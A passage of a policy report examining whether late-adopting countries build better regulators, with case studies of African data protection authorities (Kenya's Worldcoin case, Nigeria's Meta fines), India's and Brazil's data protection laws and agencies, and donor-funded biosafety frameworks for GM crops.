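Raji and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 laws create a separate authority, while Rwanda, Eswatini, Zimbabwe and Malawi give the work to an existing agency. A separate authority can still depend on a ministry. In June 2023, Data Protection Africa's *How independent are African data protection authorities?* examined 36 countries and judged that only 16 had authorities outside the control of any other public body. It found that 24 relied at least partly on the state budget and 22 could also raise money elsewhere. The head of the authority had clear protection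 against unfair removal in 11 countries and none in another 11, and the rules were ambiguous in the remaining 14.

The budget of Kenya's data protection commissioner falls under the ministry for information and communications, while Uganda's authority depends on the budget of the national IT agency. *The State of Data Protection Legislation in Africa* (Mureithi, 2024) takes both examples from a policy brief by the digital rights group Access Now. The Kenyan office had ten staff in 2021. The government approved 92 posts for the following years, but the office expected to fall 76% short of the resources its plan required.

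Angola's data protection authority has a seven-member board. The president recommends three members, the National Assembly three and the judiciary one, but the president can dissolve the board for failing in its mission. A formally weak regulator can still confront its own government, as South Africa's did when it sanctioned the justice department.

### Kenya and Worldcoin

Despite these weaknesses, some African regulators have taken on global companies. In March 2022 Kenya's Office of the Data Protection Commissioner discovered that Tools for Humanity, the American company behind the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin, was collecting sensitive data from people in Kenya by scanning their irises with a device called the Orb. The project was still in its field-test phase, so Kenya was not a late adopter in this case.

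According to the High Court's judgment in *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), the office asked the company for its legal basis in April 2022. In June, after reading the company's assessment of the privacy risks, the office told it to restrict its data processing for 60 days or until it could show a legal basis. The company said it had stopped new Orb sign-ups but refused to block its app.

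The company had claimed several legal bases for the same processing. The office replied in September, explaining how Kenyan law differs from European guidance and citing Kenya's own 2021 regulations, which allow only one basis for each activity.

A duty to register gives little protection if the regulator will register a company that is defying its orders, as the office went on to do. On 14 September the company's lawyers announced that it would go ahead with processing despite the June directive. The next day the office issued a registration certificate to the company's German affiliate, and in April 2023 it registered the American company. The two applications had followed a separate track that checked documents such as income statements.

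In May 2023 the office ordered both companies to stop collecting sensitive data. According to the organisations that later sued, the companies kept collecting it that summer, giving each person cryptocurrency worth about $50. The office and the Communications Authority, which regulates telecoms, issued a joint warning in August. JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023) reported that the data protection office also obtained a court order halting the processing of new biometric data. The office cancelled both companies' registrations in September.

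Five organisations, including the constitutional rights group Katiba Institute and the Law Society of Kenya, brought the case that led to the final ruling. In May 2025 Justice Roselyne Aburili held that the companies had not adequately assessed the risks, had obtained consent by offering cryptocurrency, and had sent data abroad without meeting the legal conditions. She ordered them to delete the data within seven days under the regulator's supervision. On 20 January 2026, three years and nine months after its first letter, the regulator confirmed the deletion, according to Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans' Worldcoin biometric data* (2026).

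Kenya got the data destroyed, which probably mattered more than a fine capped at $36,000 would have. But it took a court case as well as the regulator's work. Only individuals whose data is at stake can bring a formal complaint to the regulator, so the five organisations had to sue, which they could do because Kenya's 2010 constitution allows lawsuits in the public interest.

Kenyan courts have also limited the regulator. One ruled in early 2026 that the regulator can decide complaints and issue fines but cannot rule on constitutional violations. In November a judge set aside the 1.25 million shillings the regulator had awarded over a clinic's security cameras, because the clinic had not had a hearing. The judge added that the Act gives the regulator no express power to decide damages, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Kenyan clinic Nutrihealth wins rehearing of KSh 1.25m CCTV privacy award*. The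 regulator will hear the complaint again in January 2027.

### Nigeria and Meta

Nigeria imposed a far larger penalty in July 2024, when its Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission fined Meta, the owner of Facebook and WhatsApp, $220 million for breaking consumer protection and data protection rules. Raji and colleagues call it arguably the largest fine of its kind in Africa, where others had averaged less than $1 million. The fine is often cited as evidence of what African data protection regulators can do, although the commission is not a data protection regulator. A tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025.

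In a separate case, the Nigeria Data Protection Commission fined Meta $32.8 million in February 2025 over advertising based on users' behaviour. That October, the two sides told a court that they were settling.

A third dispute ended in September 2026, when a Lagos judge held that Meta could not rely on its contract with users to justify profiling them for advertisements. The judge gave Meta eight weeks, until November, to comply (Rijo, 2026, *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*). Also in September, another Lagos court ruled against Truecaller, a caller-identification app, holding that a user's consent does not cover their contacts' phone numbers (Eleanya, 2026, *Nigerian court says Truecaller's consent doesn't cover contacts*).

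The September ruling against Meta has a European precedent. Ireland's regulator fined Meta €390 million in January 2023 after European authorities rejected the same argument about contracts. A Nigerian claimant in 2026 could therefore use a counterargument that had already succeeded in Europe. The $220 million fine owes less to the European model because it combined data protection rules with a competition regulator's powers.

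### Whether starting late helped

A late start gave these countries tested legal language and a body of European decisions to cite. In the Worldcoin case, for example, Justice Aburili discussed two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice, including one on valid consent. Waiting to appoint a regulator seems to have added little. Cape Verde took 14 years to appoint one, which then published no fines in its first seven years. Kenya took two years at most and soon had one of the continent's busiest authorities.

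Other institutions explain much of the difference. Kenya's constitution allowed rights groups to bring cases to court, and Nigeria's competition agency had its own power to fine. Individuals in both countries can sue for compensation under their data protection laws, so enforcement does not depend entirely on the regulator. Kenya was also seeking an EU adequacy decision, which takes enforcement into account, so it had an incentive to show that its data protection office worked.

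Weak enforcement is also common in the EU, whose law served as the model. King'ori and Dorwart note that a long gap between a law and its regulator is not unique to Africa. In 2024 the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights reported that many European data protection authorities lacked the staff and money to carry out all their duties. Ireland's regulator took more than four and a half years to fine Meta over complaints filed on the day the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Kenya's office is much smaller, but the Worldcoin data was deleted in less time.

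## India and Brazil: data protection laws after long delays

India and Brazil spent longer on their data protection laws than most African states did, and they spent more of that time on public debate. India's Supreme Court pushed the government towards a law in 2017, and the main duties under the resulting law begin only in May 2027. Brazil opened its first consultation in 2010, passed its law in 2018 and had a working regulator in late 2020. Both countries have large software industries and long-standing regulators in other fields, so if delay helps follower states build better oversight, it should have helped in these two countries.

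### India's court ruling and expert committee

In 2017 India had no general data protection law, only a data security provision in its information technology act and rules made under it. An expert group had reviewed foreign statutes and recommended a privacy law in 2012, but none of the drafts that followed reached Parliament. A lawsuit over Aadhaar, the biometric identity system in which more than a billion people have enrolled, revived the effort. The government argued that the constitution guaranteed no right to privacy. In August 2017, in *Puttaswamy v Union of India*, nine judges held unanimously that it did guarantee one. The lead opinion surveyed British, American, Canadian, South African and European case law, and urged the government to set up a data protection regime.

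The government had appointed a committee a few weeks earlier under B.N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge. The committee's work is the clearest case of deliberate study in either country. It published a white paper comparing how other jurisdictions handled each issue, took public comments, held meetings in four cities, and delivered a report and a draft bill in July 2018. The committee said India needed an approach distinct from the American, European and Chinese ones.

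The draft still followed the European template closely, with an independent authority and fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover. The committee could learn from the record of the EU's 1995 Directive, but the GDPR had applied for only two months and had produced almost no results to examine.

One big departure was a requirement to keep a copy of all personal data in India. The committee argued that this would help the police obtain evidence and support an Indian AI industry. Reuters reported in August 2018 that American technology companies planned to lobby harder against the requirement. Some Indian companies pushed for it. Mukesh Ambani, whose Reliance group owns the mobile network Jio, called in January 2019 for a movement against "data colonisation" by foreign firms.

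### The 2019 bill and its withdrawal

The information technology ministry spent 17 months revising the draft. The bill it introduced in December 2019 required local copies only of sensitive data, such as health and financial records. This change addressed part of the foreign companies' objection.

It also loosened the limits on the state. Under the 2018 draft, security agencies were exempt from most of the law's duties only if Parliament had authorised the data processing by statute and the processing was necessary and proportionate. The 2019 bill let the government exempt any agency by written order. The ministry also replaced the panel that would choose the regulator's members, which a senior judge was to lead, with one made up of civil servants, giving the government more control over the regulator. Srikrishna told the *Economic Times* that the bill could turn India into an "Orwellian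 state". Neither change seems meant to fix a fault in European practice.

A joint parliamentary committee then took two years to review the bill, partly because of the pandemic. It held more than 70 sittings, heard from Indian and foreign technology companies, and proposed 81 amendments in December 2021. Some followed European rules, such as a 72-hour deadline for reporting data breaches. Others went well beyond those rules by extending the law to non-personal data and treating some social media platforms as publishers. Several opposition members dissented over the exemptions for the state.

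Technology companies disliked the bill's new burdens, and privacy groups disliked its exemptions. The government withdrew the bill in August 2022. The minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, gave the number of amendments as the reason, and officials also said the bill would have been hard on start-ups.

### The 2023 Act

The ministry published a much shorter draft in November 2022. Its explanatory note listed the foreign laws the ministry had reviewed, from Singapore, Australia and the EU, along with a proposed American federal law. European regulators had by then been enforcing the GDPR for more than four years, so the delay had given India a record of enforcement to study. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, the junior minister, called the European approach too absolutist for a country with so many start-ups.

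Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, within a week of its introduction. The Act lets companies send data to any country that the government has not restricted, which gave foreign companies most of what they had wanted since 2018. It also drops the stricter rules for sensitive data, the right to move one's data between services, and compensation for individuals. The highest fine is 2.5 billion rupees (about $30 million in 2023) instead of a share of turnover, so the largest companies face a much lower maximum than they would have under the committee's 4%.

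A lighter law is a reasonable response to complaints about the cost of complying with the GDPR, and the ministry had read the alternatives. But it did not publish the more than 20,000 comments it received on the draft, so outsiders cannot tell whether evidence from abroad or pressure from companies led to a given change.

The exemptions for the state grew again. The government can exempt any public body by notification on grounds such as sovereignty or public order, and the Act does not require the exemption to be necessary or proportionate. Vaishnaw replied to critics that the GDPR has more exemptions than the Indian law, but counting them is a poor test because a single exemption can remove an entire agency from the law. A better argument would have been that EU law leaves national security to the member states. Indian courts can still apply the proportionality test from the 2017 judgment,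 but only if someone learns of the surveillance and sues.

The ministry took another 17 months to publish draft rules, in January 2025, and issued the final ones that November. The rules take effect in three phases: the provisions setting up the regulator at once, registration of consent managers after a year, and companies' main duties after 18 months. A change to India's freedom-of-information law also took effect at once, 18 months before companies have to comply with most of the Act. It gave the state new grounds for secrecy by removing a clause requiring officials to weigh the public interest before withholding personal information.

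### Consent managers

India's most original idea is the consent manager, a company through which people can give, review and withdraw permission for many apps and websites in one place. Rijo (2026) explains in *India opens consent manager registration with a ₹2 crore net worth floor* that consent software on European websites serves the website that installs it. An Indian consent manager, by contrast, registers with the regulator and owes its duties to the individual. The rules require it to pass data along in a form it cannot read.

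This departure addresses consent fatigue, a known problem in Europe, where people click through so many consent requests that few read them. The Srikrishna committee had discussed the problem, but the design came mostly from India's own financial system. In 2016 the Reserve Bank of India created a licence for "account aggregators", which carry bank records between institutions with the customer's consent, and banks began using them in 2021. The minimum net worth for a consent manager, 20 million rupees (roughly $200,000), matches the central bank's threshold for account aggregators. iSPIRT, a group of software entrepreneurs, promoted the wider model, so domestic industry helped shape it.

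Nobody yet knows whether India's consent manager system works. IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026) reported that eligible companies could apply to become consent managers from 13 November 2026, but people will not be able to act through them until May 2027. It is also unclear how consent managers will earn money without depending on the companies they are supposed to be independent of.

### A Board without members

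Companies that want to register apply to the Data Protection Board of India, which had no members when registration opened. The ministry invited applications for a chairperson and four members on 6 May 2026, almost six months after formally setting up the Board. The ministry had still not finalised the appointments on 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). Verma (2026), in *DPDP Dilemma*, asked whether the Board was ready for the companies that wanted to register.

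The vacancies already affect people with complaints. In *India's Data Protection Board*, Chaudhary (2026) noted in August that courts had been referring litigants to the Board, and described it as "established in law, absent in fact". The harm is limited for now, because companies' main duties and the penalties do not start until May 2027. If the government appoints the members soon, they will have a few months before then to hire staff and write procedures. The ministry is still adjusting the law. An order covered in India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) settled questions about data audits and consent for children and people with disabilities.

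The dispute over the Board's independence will continue even after its seats are filled. Siddiqui (2026), in *Is India's Data Protection Board Independent Enough To Protect You?*, warns against assuming that a regulator is independent because a statute created it. The government, itself one of the country's largest users of personal data, appoints every member for a two-year term that it can renew, so members who want to stay need its approval. The Board can investigate breaches and impose fines, but the government makes the rules. The authority proposed in the 2018 draft would have written its own regulations.

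### Brazil's two consultations

Brazil's Ministry of Justice put a draft data protection bill online in November 2010 and took comments until April 2011. The draft largely followed the EU's 1995 Directive. The ministry published no new draft until January 2015. In between, the government prioritized the Marco Civil, a law on internet users' rights that Congress passed in 2014 after Edward Snowden revealed that the United States had spied on Brazil's president.

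The earlier drafts relied heavily on consent. After businesses objected in the second consultation, the ministry added the European legal ground of "legitimate interests", which lets a company use data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. Meta relied on this ground nine years later.

The bill reached Congress in May 2016 and competed with a less strict one that the advertising industry favoured. Deputies held hearings for two years, then moved quickly in 2018. The Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy misused the data of millions of Facebook users, broke in March. The GDPR took effect in May, and the government wanted to join the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that expects its members to protect data. Technology trade associations and digital-rights groups publicly supported the same text. The Senate passed it unanimously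 in July.

The final law resembles the GDPR, with some local changes. It lets lenders use personal data to protect credit, a ground the GDPR does not list, and caps fines at 2% of a company's Brazilian revenue or 50 million reais (about $9 million), whichever is lower. In 2019 President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed a right to human review of automated decisions, arguing that it would make many start-ups' business models unworkable and interfere with credit scoring. Like the Srikrishna committee, Congress finished too early to learn from the GDPR's results. The eight years mainly gave Brazil time to negotiate a text that both companies and campaigners could accept.

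### From presidential office to regulatory agency

President Michel Temer signed Brazil's data protection law in August 2018 but vetoed the articles creating a regulator, because under the constitution only the executive can propose a new agency. That December, he created one inside the presidency. The National Data Protection Authority, or ANPD, began work when its first president took office in November 2020, two months after the law had taken effect. Congress had postponed penalties until August 2021, citing the pandemic.

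Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, started with 36 management posts and no staff of its own, according to its *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado 2025* (2026). It borrowed employees from other public bodies and relied on the presidency for its budget and equipment. Three of its first five directors had military backgrounds. In 2020 the OECD recommended that Brazil make the authority fully independent.

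ANPD gained independence in stages. It became a separate legal entity in 2022, and in 2023 the government attached it to the Justice Ministry instead of the presidency. A provisional measure of September 2025 made it a regulatory agency, with the same status as the telecoms and energy regulators, and Congress confirmed the change in February 2026. *Decreto 12881* (2026) now guarantees its administrative and financial autonomy and its freedom to decide cases. The president chooses the directors and the legislature approves them for fixed terms, now five years. Seats can still stay empty, however. One director's term ended in November 2025, and *Balanço da Agenda Regulatória 2025–2026* (Machado and Vieira, 2026) listed only four directors in August 2026.

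The authority's funding has not kept up with its status. In *Importância, planejamento, propostas e ações da Agência Nacional de Proteção de Dados*, its president, Ortunho Junior (2025), gave Brazilian deputies these figures.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 77 | 121 | 141 | 157 |
| Budget, million reais | 38.1 | 36.8 | 23.9 | 14.0 |

ANPD's staff doubled while its budget fell by 63%. The film agency, the next poorest of the twelve federal regulators he compared, had three times as much money. The government has authorised 213 temporary staff and 200 permanent specialists for ANPD. But in September 2025 it also put ANPD in charge of enforcing a new law on children's online safety, and many of the new staff will work on that.

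### The order against Meta

In its best-known decision, ANPD ordered Meta on 2 July 2024 to stop training generative AI on what Brazilians had posted publicly on its platforms. Meta had changed its privacy policy to allow this from 26 June. FPF's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* explains ANPD's reasoning.

Meta claimed a legitimate interest in the data, but the authority objected. Photographs and posts can reveal a person's religion, politics or sexuality, and Brazilian law does not accept legitimate interests as a ground for using such sensitive data. Even for other data, a company must respect people's reasonable expectations, and people who had posted for friends and family years earlier could not have expected this use. The authority also thought Meta had told users too little and had not shown how the training served the best interests of children, as the law requires.

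Meta had notified its European users by email and in its apps, while Brazilians would have learned of the change only by looking up the policy. A Brazilian who wanted to refuse had to go through eight steps to reach the form. Meta had also paused its plans in the EU in mid-June at the request of Ireland's regulator. ANPD could see from Meta's treatment of Europeans that the company could treat Brazilians better, without waiting for years of foreign results.

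The fine for disobeying was 50,000 reais a day, or $8,820, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2024). Meta's revenue that year averaged about $450 million a day, so the fine can hardly explain why Meta complied. Brazil is WhatsApp's second-largest market, which probably mattered more. NDTV reported that Meta also switched off its generative AI tools in Brazil during the talks, including one that made stickers for WhatsApp.

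The authority upheld the order on 10 July because Meta had promised improvements without dates or proof. It lifted the suspension on 30 August, after Meta produced a plan and agreed to notify users at least 30 days before training began, give users and non-users an easier way to object, and replace identifying details with codes before training. Meta still could not use the data of anyone under 18.

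These were real gains in two months, but the authority did not decide the main legal question, which was whether a company can rely on legitimate interests to train AI at all. It left that to a continuing inspection. It also did not establish whether Meta had trained on Brazilians' data before the suspension, or what should happen to that data.

Ronaldo Lemos of the Institute of Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro objected that ANPD had punished the only large technology company to announce its plans clearly and in advance, and that this would teach others to keep quiet. He has a point, since a regulator that acts on published policies will mostly catch companies that publish them. But Meta's announcement was much less clear to Brazilians than to Europeans, and ANPD's remedy was better notice. To answer Lemos's objection, ANPD would have to inspect companies that have announced nothing,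 which takes technical staff.

### The regulator's role in the AI bill

Brazil's AI bill would make ANPD the coordinator of a national system of AI regulation, and existing regulators would stay in charge of their own sectors. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024. Like the EU's AI Act, it puts heavier duties on riskier systems. Before the vote, senators took social media recommendation systems off the high-risk list, a change technology companies had sought.

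The bill has been in the Chamber of Deputies ever since. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed a vote because the text was unfinished and he wanted an agreement with the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). In July, Startupi reported that the vote would wait until after the October elections (*Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*, 2026). The electoral court's rules on AI already applied to the campaign.

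By 1 October deputies had attached 37 other proposals to the bill, according to Senado Federal's *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The bill was still in the Chamber in early November, when *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (Caldero, 2026) described its requirement that AI developers pay copyright holders. Although Motta's reasons for waiting were about votes rather than evidence, the wait has let deputies watch the EU postpone its own rules for high-risk systems, and they could still use that experience.

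Having ANPD regulate AI would avoid the years it takes to set up a new regulator, and the Meta case gave it some relevant experience. But the agency could be overloaded, because it would take on AI soon after children's safety, with two sets of recruits still learning the work.

### What the years of delay produced

The table divides each country's delay into stages.

| Stage | Months | What came of it |
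|---|---|---|
| **India** | | |
| Srikrishna committee, 2017–2018 | 12 | Study of foreign laws, public comments, a full draft |
| Ministry's revision, 2018–2019 | 17 | Consent managers added, limits on the state weakened |
| Parliamentary review, 2019–2021 | 24 | 81 amendments to a bill later withdrawn |
| Withdrawal and new law, 2021–2023 | 20 | A shorter law, after a review of foreign laws |
| Waiting for rules, 2023–2025 | 27 | 17 months without a draft, then consultation |
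| Board without members, 2025–2026 | 12 | Drift |
| **Brazil** | | |
| Consultations, 2010–2016 | 66 | Two rounds of comments, with 45 months between them |
| Congress, 2016–2018 | 27 | Hearings and a widely supported text |
| Law without a working regulator, 2018–2020 | 27 | Mostly drift |

India did most of its study in the first year. Later revisions drew on foreign experience, especially to simplify the law, but they also gave ministers repeated chances to remove safeguards. Srikrishna's draft included an independent authority and required state surveillance to be necessary, and both provisions were gone by 2023. A long public debate can make a law worse in this way if the government controls the drafting and is one of the bodies the law should restrain.

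Brazil's delay was no more efficient than India's, but its government appointed a regulator, ANPD, within about two years of passing the law and improved the regulator afterwards. Generative AI reached Brazil almost as soon as it reached the United States, so Brazil had no adoption lag in which to prepare. But by the time Meta changed its policy, ANPD had nearly four years of practice and could cite its own guidance on legitimate interests. India had also passed its law by then, but had no one to apply it.

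ANPD's record is otherwise modest. Between 2021 and late 2025 it finished 27 inspections and imposed six sanctions. The first was a fine of 14,400 reais, about $3,000, on a small telemarketing company. Cases that ended in 2023 took 474 days on average, and those that ended in 2024 took 609. In 2025 ANPD concluded no sanction cases and completed none of the new regulations it had planned. But the law firm Lefosse counted three times as many new supervisory proceedings by November 2025 as in all of 2024. Biometric Update reported that ANPD had told the company behind Worldcoin, whose iris scans Kenya's High Court also condemned, to stop paying people for biometric data. ANPD achieves more through orders and negotiation than through fines, which suits its budget of about $2.5 million.

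India already had experienced regulators, so inexperience does not explain its slower start. Its central bank had licensed and supervised data intermediaries years before the Act, and its securities regulator has fined large companies for decades. The government knew how to build a capable regulator but chose a weaker design for the one body that would also have to judge the government's own use of data.

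## Biosafety rules written with international donor support

India and Brazil passed data protection laws long after companies had begun collecting personal data there. By contrast, many poorer countries drafted laws on genetically modified (GM) crops before anyone had asked to plant them, usually with foreign money and advice. Some of these countries still have no GM crops to regulate.

Scientists make most GM crops by inserting genes, often from another species, into a plant. Bt cotton, for example, carries bacterial genes that make it poisonous to certain caterpillars. Critics worry that inserted genes will spread to wild plants, that pests will evolve resistance, and that farmers will come to depend on seed companies. Commercial planting began in 1996 and covered 209.8 million hectares in 27 countries in 2024, according to *Regulatory provisions for post-release monitoring of genetically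 modified organisms in Africa* (Njagi, Muriuki and colleagues, 2026). South Africa approved its first GM crop in 1997. Nigeria followed in 2018 and Ghana in 2022, so both had more than twenty years of foreign harvests to study.

### The Cartagena Protocol

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety is a treaty on moving living modified organisms across borders. Governments adopted it in January 2000, and it took effect in September 2003. It covers organisms with a new combination of genetic material obtained through modern biotechnology, a definition that Argentina later used in its rule for gene-edited crops. The importing country must consent, based on a risk assessment, before the first shipment of seed for planting. Lighter procedures apply to grain for food, animal feed or processing.

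To carry out the treaty, a country needs people who can receive and judge applications. A national biosafety framework is the set of arrangements for doing this. It consists of a government policy on biotechnology, a law, a body that assesses and decides on applications, a system for monitoring and enforcement, and ways for the public to take part.

### A hundred frameworks in eighteen months

The Global Environment Facility (GEF), a fund that pays for environmental projects in poorer countries, agreed in November 2000 to help up to 100 countries write biosafety frameworks, and later added 30 more. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) ran the work. The GEF Evaluation Office's *Evaluation of GEF Support for Biosafety* (2006) describes the procedure, which was the same in every country.

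A government first chose an agency to run its project, appointed a coordinator and formed a committee, mostly of officials from the ministries concerned. It then had 18 months to produce the framework. It spent the first six surveying the country's biotechnology, existing laws and experts, the next six analysing the results and holding consultations, and the last six drafting. The GEF gave each country between $91,500 and $220,000, and most governments added about half that amount.

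UNEP had few staff to send, so it supplied toolkits, five guides to the successive phases. One regional coordinator was responsible for 39 countries. By August 2005 UNEP's team had never visited 23 of the 120 countries then in the project and had visited another 62 only once. Many countries received the guides too late to make full use of them. The projects finished by August 2005 had taken 28 months on average.

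The GEF also lowered its goal from working biosafety systems to completed draft frameworks. Twelve countries, including India, China, Mexico and Kenya, received separate grants of $500,000 to $1 million to put a framework into practice.

### The 2006 evaluation

The evaluators visited 11 countries, interviewed people in eight others by phone, and read the 38 frameworks that countries had completed by June 2005. They grouped the countries they studied most closely by how much experience each had with GM organisms at the start. Five were already developing and regulating them, four had some research and field trials, and nine had done little or nothing.

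The project worked well in countries with experience, which could fit the support into their existing systems, but much less well in the others, which needed the support more. UNEP did not know each country well enough to give detailed advice, and for a long time nobody on its team had legal training.

Training in risk assessment stayed introductory. Most countries held a general course, and most of the projects with larger grants provided one week of intensive training. The evaluators asked people in 17 countries to rate UNEP's advice on science, risk assessment and enforcement. Ratings were low in ten countries and high in one.

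The ratings also suggest that the countries could learn little from results abroad. Four countries rated UNEP highly for supplying foreign laws and regulations, but none rated it highly for its examples of risk assessment and management. Foreign laws provide wording that drafters can copy, but officials need examples of how other regulators weighed the evidence when they have to decide on a crop.

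The frameworks were often too big for the countries that had to run them. All the new draft laws called for a full scientific advisory committee and new institutions. Yet in 62% of the countries assessed, shortages of scientists and equipment would seriously limit such a committee. Few governments tried to extend the plant-health and customs inspections they already ran. Some countries with very little expertise listed dozens of specialists in the treaty's database, while India and Malaysia listed none. The evaluators warned of "paper compliance", in which a law exists but hardly anyone applies it.

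They also credited the GEF with speeding up ratification, because 31 of the 38 countries with completed frameworks had ratified the treaty. This is weak evidence of an effect, since governments that were keen to ratify probably also finished their drafts sooner.

A separate survey, reported in *UNEP-GEF Toolkits Evaluation* (De Cock Buning, Haker and colleagues, 2005), found more favourable views of the toolkits. It received 110 replies to 540 questionnaires. Of the respondents, 78% found the guides consistent with the Protocol and 79% found them useful to their country. But half the replies came from government, and some respondents were in effect evaluating their own work. The main evaluators asked in 11 countries how well the guides suited national needs and got a low rating in seven.

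### Where the frameworks stood ten years later

By the time of the final evaluation, 123 countries had taken part in the project, which cost the GEF $33.9 million. *Terminal Evaluation of the Project "Development of National Biosafety Frameworks"* (Risoli and Niggebrügge, 2016) estimated that 25–30% of them had moved steadily towards a working system. Another 25–30% had taken no significant steps. The remaining 40–50% had, for example, a law and a responsible authority, but lacked regulations or procedures for handling applications.

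They also scored 37 of the frameworks and rated 23 at least moderately satisfactory. In *Terminal Evaluation Review form*, a check on their work by the GEF's evaluators, Watts (2017) noted that countries that spent more did not produce better frameworks. Only 11 of the 37 countries said they had a mechanism for funding their framework from the national budget, and 13 said they had none.

Risoli and Niggebrügge attribute the weaker results to inexperience, a shortage of skilled people and fragmented institutions, much as the first evaluation had. This counts against the idea that delay explains good regulation, because nearly all these countries came late to GM crops and had the same treaty, guides and timetable. The differences between them must come mostly from something else.

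Larger grants did not guarantee a working system either. Four African countries received larger grants for projects that ran from 2002 to 2006, according to UNEP (2012). The table shows what followed, using dates from Njagi and colleagues and from *Biosafety regulatory frameworks in Kenya, Nigeria, Uganda and Sweden* (Ongu, Olayide and colleagues, 2023).

| Country | Biosafety law | Use of GM crops |
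|---|---|---|
| Cameroon | 2003 | None grown commercially |
| Namibia | 2006 | None grown, and no public record of development |
| Kenya | 2009 | Trials of eight kinds of plant, then commercial Bt cotton |
| Uganda | None in force | Trials of seven crops, none grown commercially |

Uganda has a working biosafety committee but no biosafety law. The committee dates from 1996 and has approved field trials since 2006 under a general law on scientific research. Parliament passed a biosafety bill in 2017 and a revised one in 2018, but the president had still not signed it when Ongu and colleagues published their study. The committee can therefore supervise experiments, but Uganda has no legal way to sell the resulting seed to farmers.

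### Effects on research and approvals

Some development experts thought the frameworks were failing for a different reason, that they brought so few crops to market. McLean, Foley and Pehu (2012) examined this problem for the World Bank in *The Status and Impact of Biosafety Regulation in Developing Economies*. According to a summary by the IISD (2012), a research institute, they found that only a few developing countries had gone beyond implementing the Protocol to build regulation predictable enough to attract private investment, and that very few did public research on such crops. They argued that money spent on developing better varieties would be wasted where there was no clear path to market.

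They recommended that regulators focus on plausible harms, weigh environmental benefits as well as risks, and consider food security. They also wanted neighbouring countries to align their risk assessments so that each small state would not need a full set of experts.

The World Bank's abstract lists obstacles including weak political and financial commitment, competing or redundant training projects, and "the absence of products to regulate". The last obstacle is circular, because regulators gain skill by deciding applications, but companies and research institutes are reluctant to apply where regulators lack skill.

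McLean and her co-authors treated access to GM crops as the main benefit, and she had a professional interest in the remedy. The World Bank's *New Partnership to Develop Tools for Environmental Risk assessment of agricultural biotechnology* (2012) notes that she directed the Center for Environmental Risk Assessment. The centre belonged to the research foundation of ILSI, a scientific body whose members include food and agricultural companies. Three months after the study appeared, the World Bank announced a $1.2 million grant for a partnership between her centre and the OECD to help countries make their biosafety rules more efficient and more alike. ISAAA's *World Bank Grant to Foster Technical Cooperation on Biosafety* (2012) lists Paraguay, Tanzania, Kenya, Bangladesh and Vietnam as the first participants. The diagnosis may still be sound, and the GEF's evaluators had also complained of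 poor coordination among donors.

### Monitoring crops after release

A regulator's work continues after it approves a crop, because some harms appear only when farmers plant it widely. Njagi and colleagues compared the rules for this stage in 26 African countries. The rules in 24 of them include monitoring, but only those in Kenya and South Africa explain how to do it.

There are two main kinds of monitoring. Case-specific monitoring checks for a risk that the original assessment identified, such as bollworms becoming resistant to Bt cotton. General surveillance looks for effects that nobody predicted, through questionnaires given to farmers, complaints and published research.

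Some of the legal requirements would be almost impossible to carry out. Laws in Zambia (2007), Sudan (2010) and Nigeria (2015) all require 150 years of monitoring for GM trees, although farmers have grown GM crops commercially for only thirty years. The repeated figure suggests that the drafters used a common template instead of assessing the risk separately.

Brazil's regulator has relaxed its monitoring rules with experience. It required monitoring plans for all commercial GM organisms in 2008, allowed simpler methods in 2011, and in 2021 exempted organisms whose risks its assessors judged negligible. None of the African systems in the comparison offers such an exemption. Njagi and colleagues recommend considering one and object to blanket 20-year monitoring periods for short-lived organisms such as GM mosquitoes. Two of them have a stake in these rules because they work for an American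 foundation's programme on technologies of this kind.

In most of the African countries that grow GM crops, the company or institute that obtained the permit does most of the monitoring. Regulators in several countries also make their own checks, and South Africa gives its biodiversity institute a separate duty to look for environmental harm. No country that answered the survey published the permit holders' reports. Kenya's regulator has received one every year since 2021 but has released none. Njagi works for that regulator, which makes her team's criticism of it more credible. The EU's food safety authority, by contrast, publishes its reviews of the annual reports on the one GM maize grown there.

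### Europe, the United States and seed companies

Both supporters and opponents of GM crops accuse outsiders of writing Africa's biosafety rules. Supporters usually blame Europe. Ongu and colleagues observe that many African laws followed the EU's precautionary approach, which restricts a product when its safety is uncertain, rather than the more liberal American one. They list reasons given by other scholars, including European aid, campaigns by European NGOs, and the ties of African elites to Europe. Trade may matter most, because Europe buys about 40% of sub-Saharan Africa's farm exports, six times as much as the United States does.

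The pattern of adoption fits the trade explanation. Seven of the eight African countries that grow GM crops commercially began with cotton, which posed little threat to food exports. But people also object less to GM fibre than to GM food, so the same pattern could reflect politics at home.

Ongu and colleagues doubt that European influence is still as strong as critics say. Kenya and Nigeria have approved GM crops despite Europe's reluctance. They use the Protocol's definition of a GM organism, which is narrower than the one in EU law. Their regulators also took a different approach to gene-edited plants.

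Opponents of GM crops point to American funding. The United States never joined the Protocol, but its aid agency, USAID, funded the Program for Biosafety Systems, which advised African and Asian governments on biosafety laws and field trials. The World Bank's partnership with McLean's centre also brought an organisation with industry ties into the training of regulators. Neither case shows that an American adviser or a seed company dictated a particular clause. Company influence is easier to see in monitoring. The law makes the permit holder responsible for gathering most of the evidence about its own product, and the public never sees that evidence, so the company has influence without lobbying.

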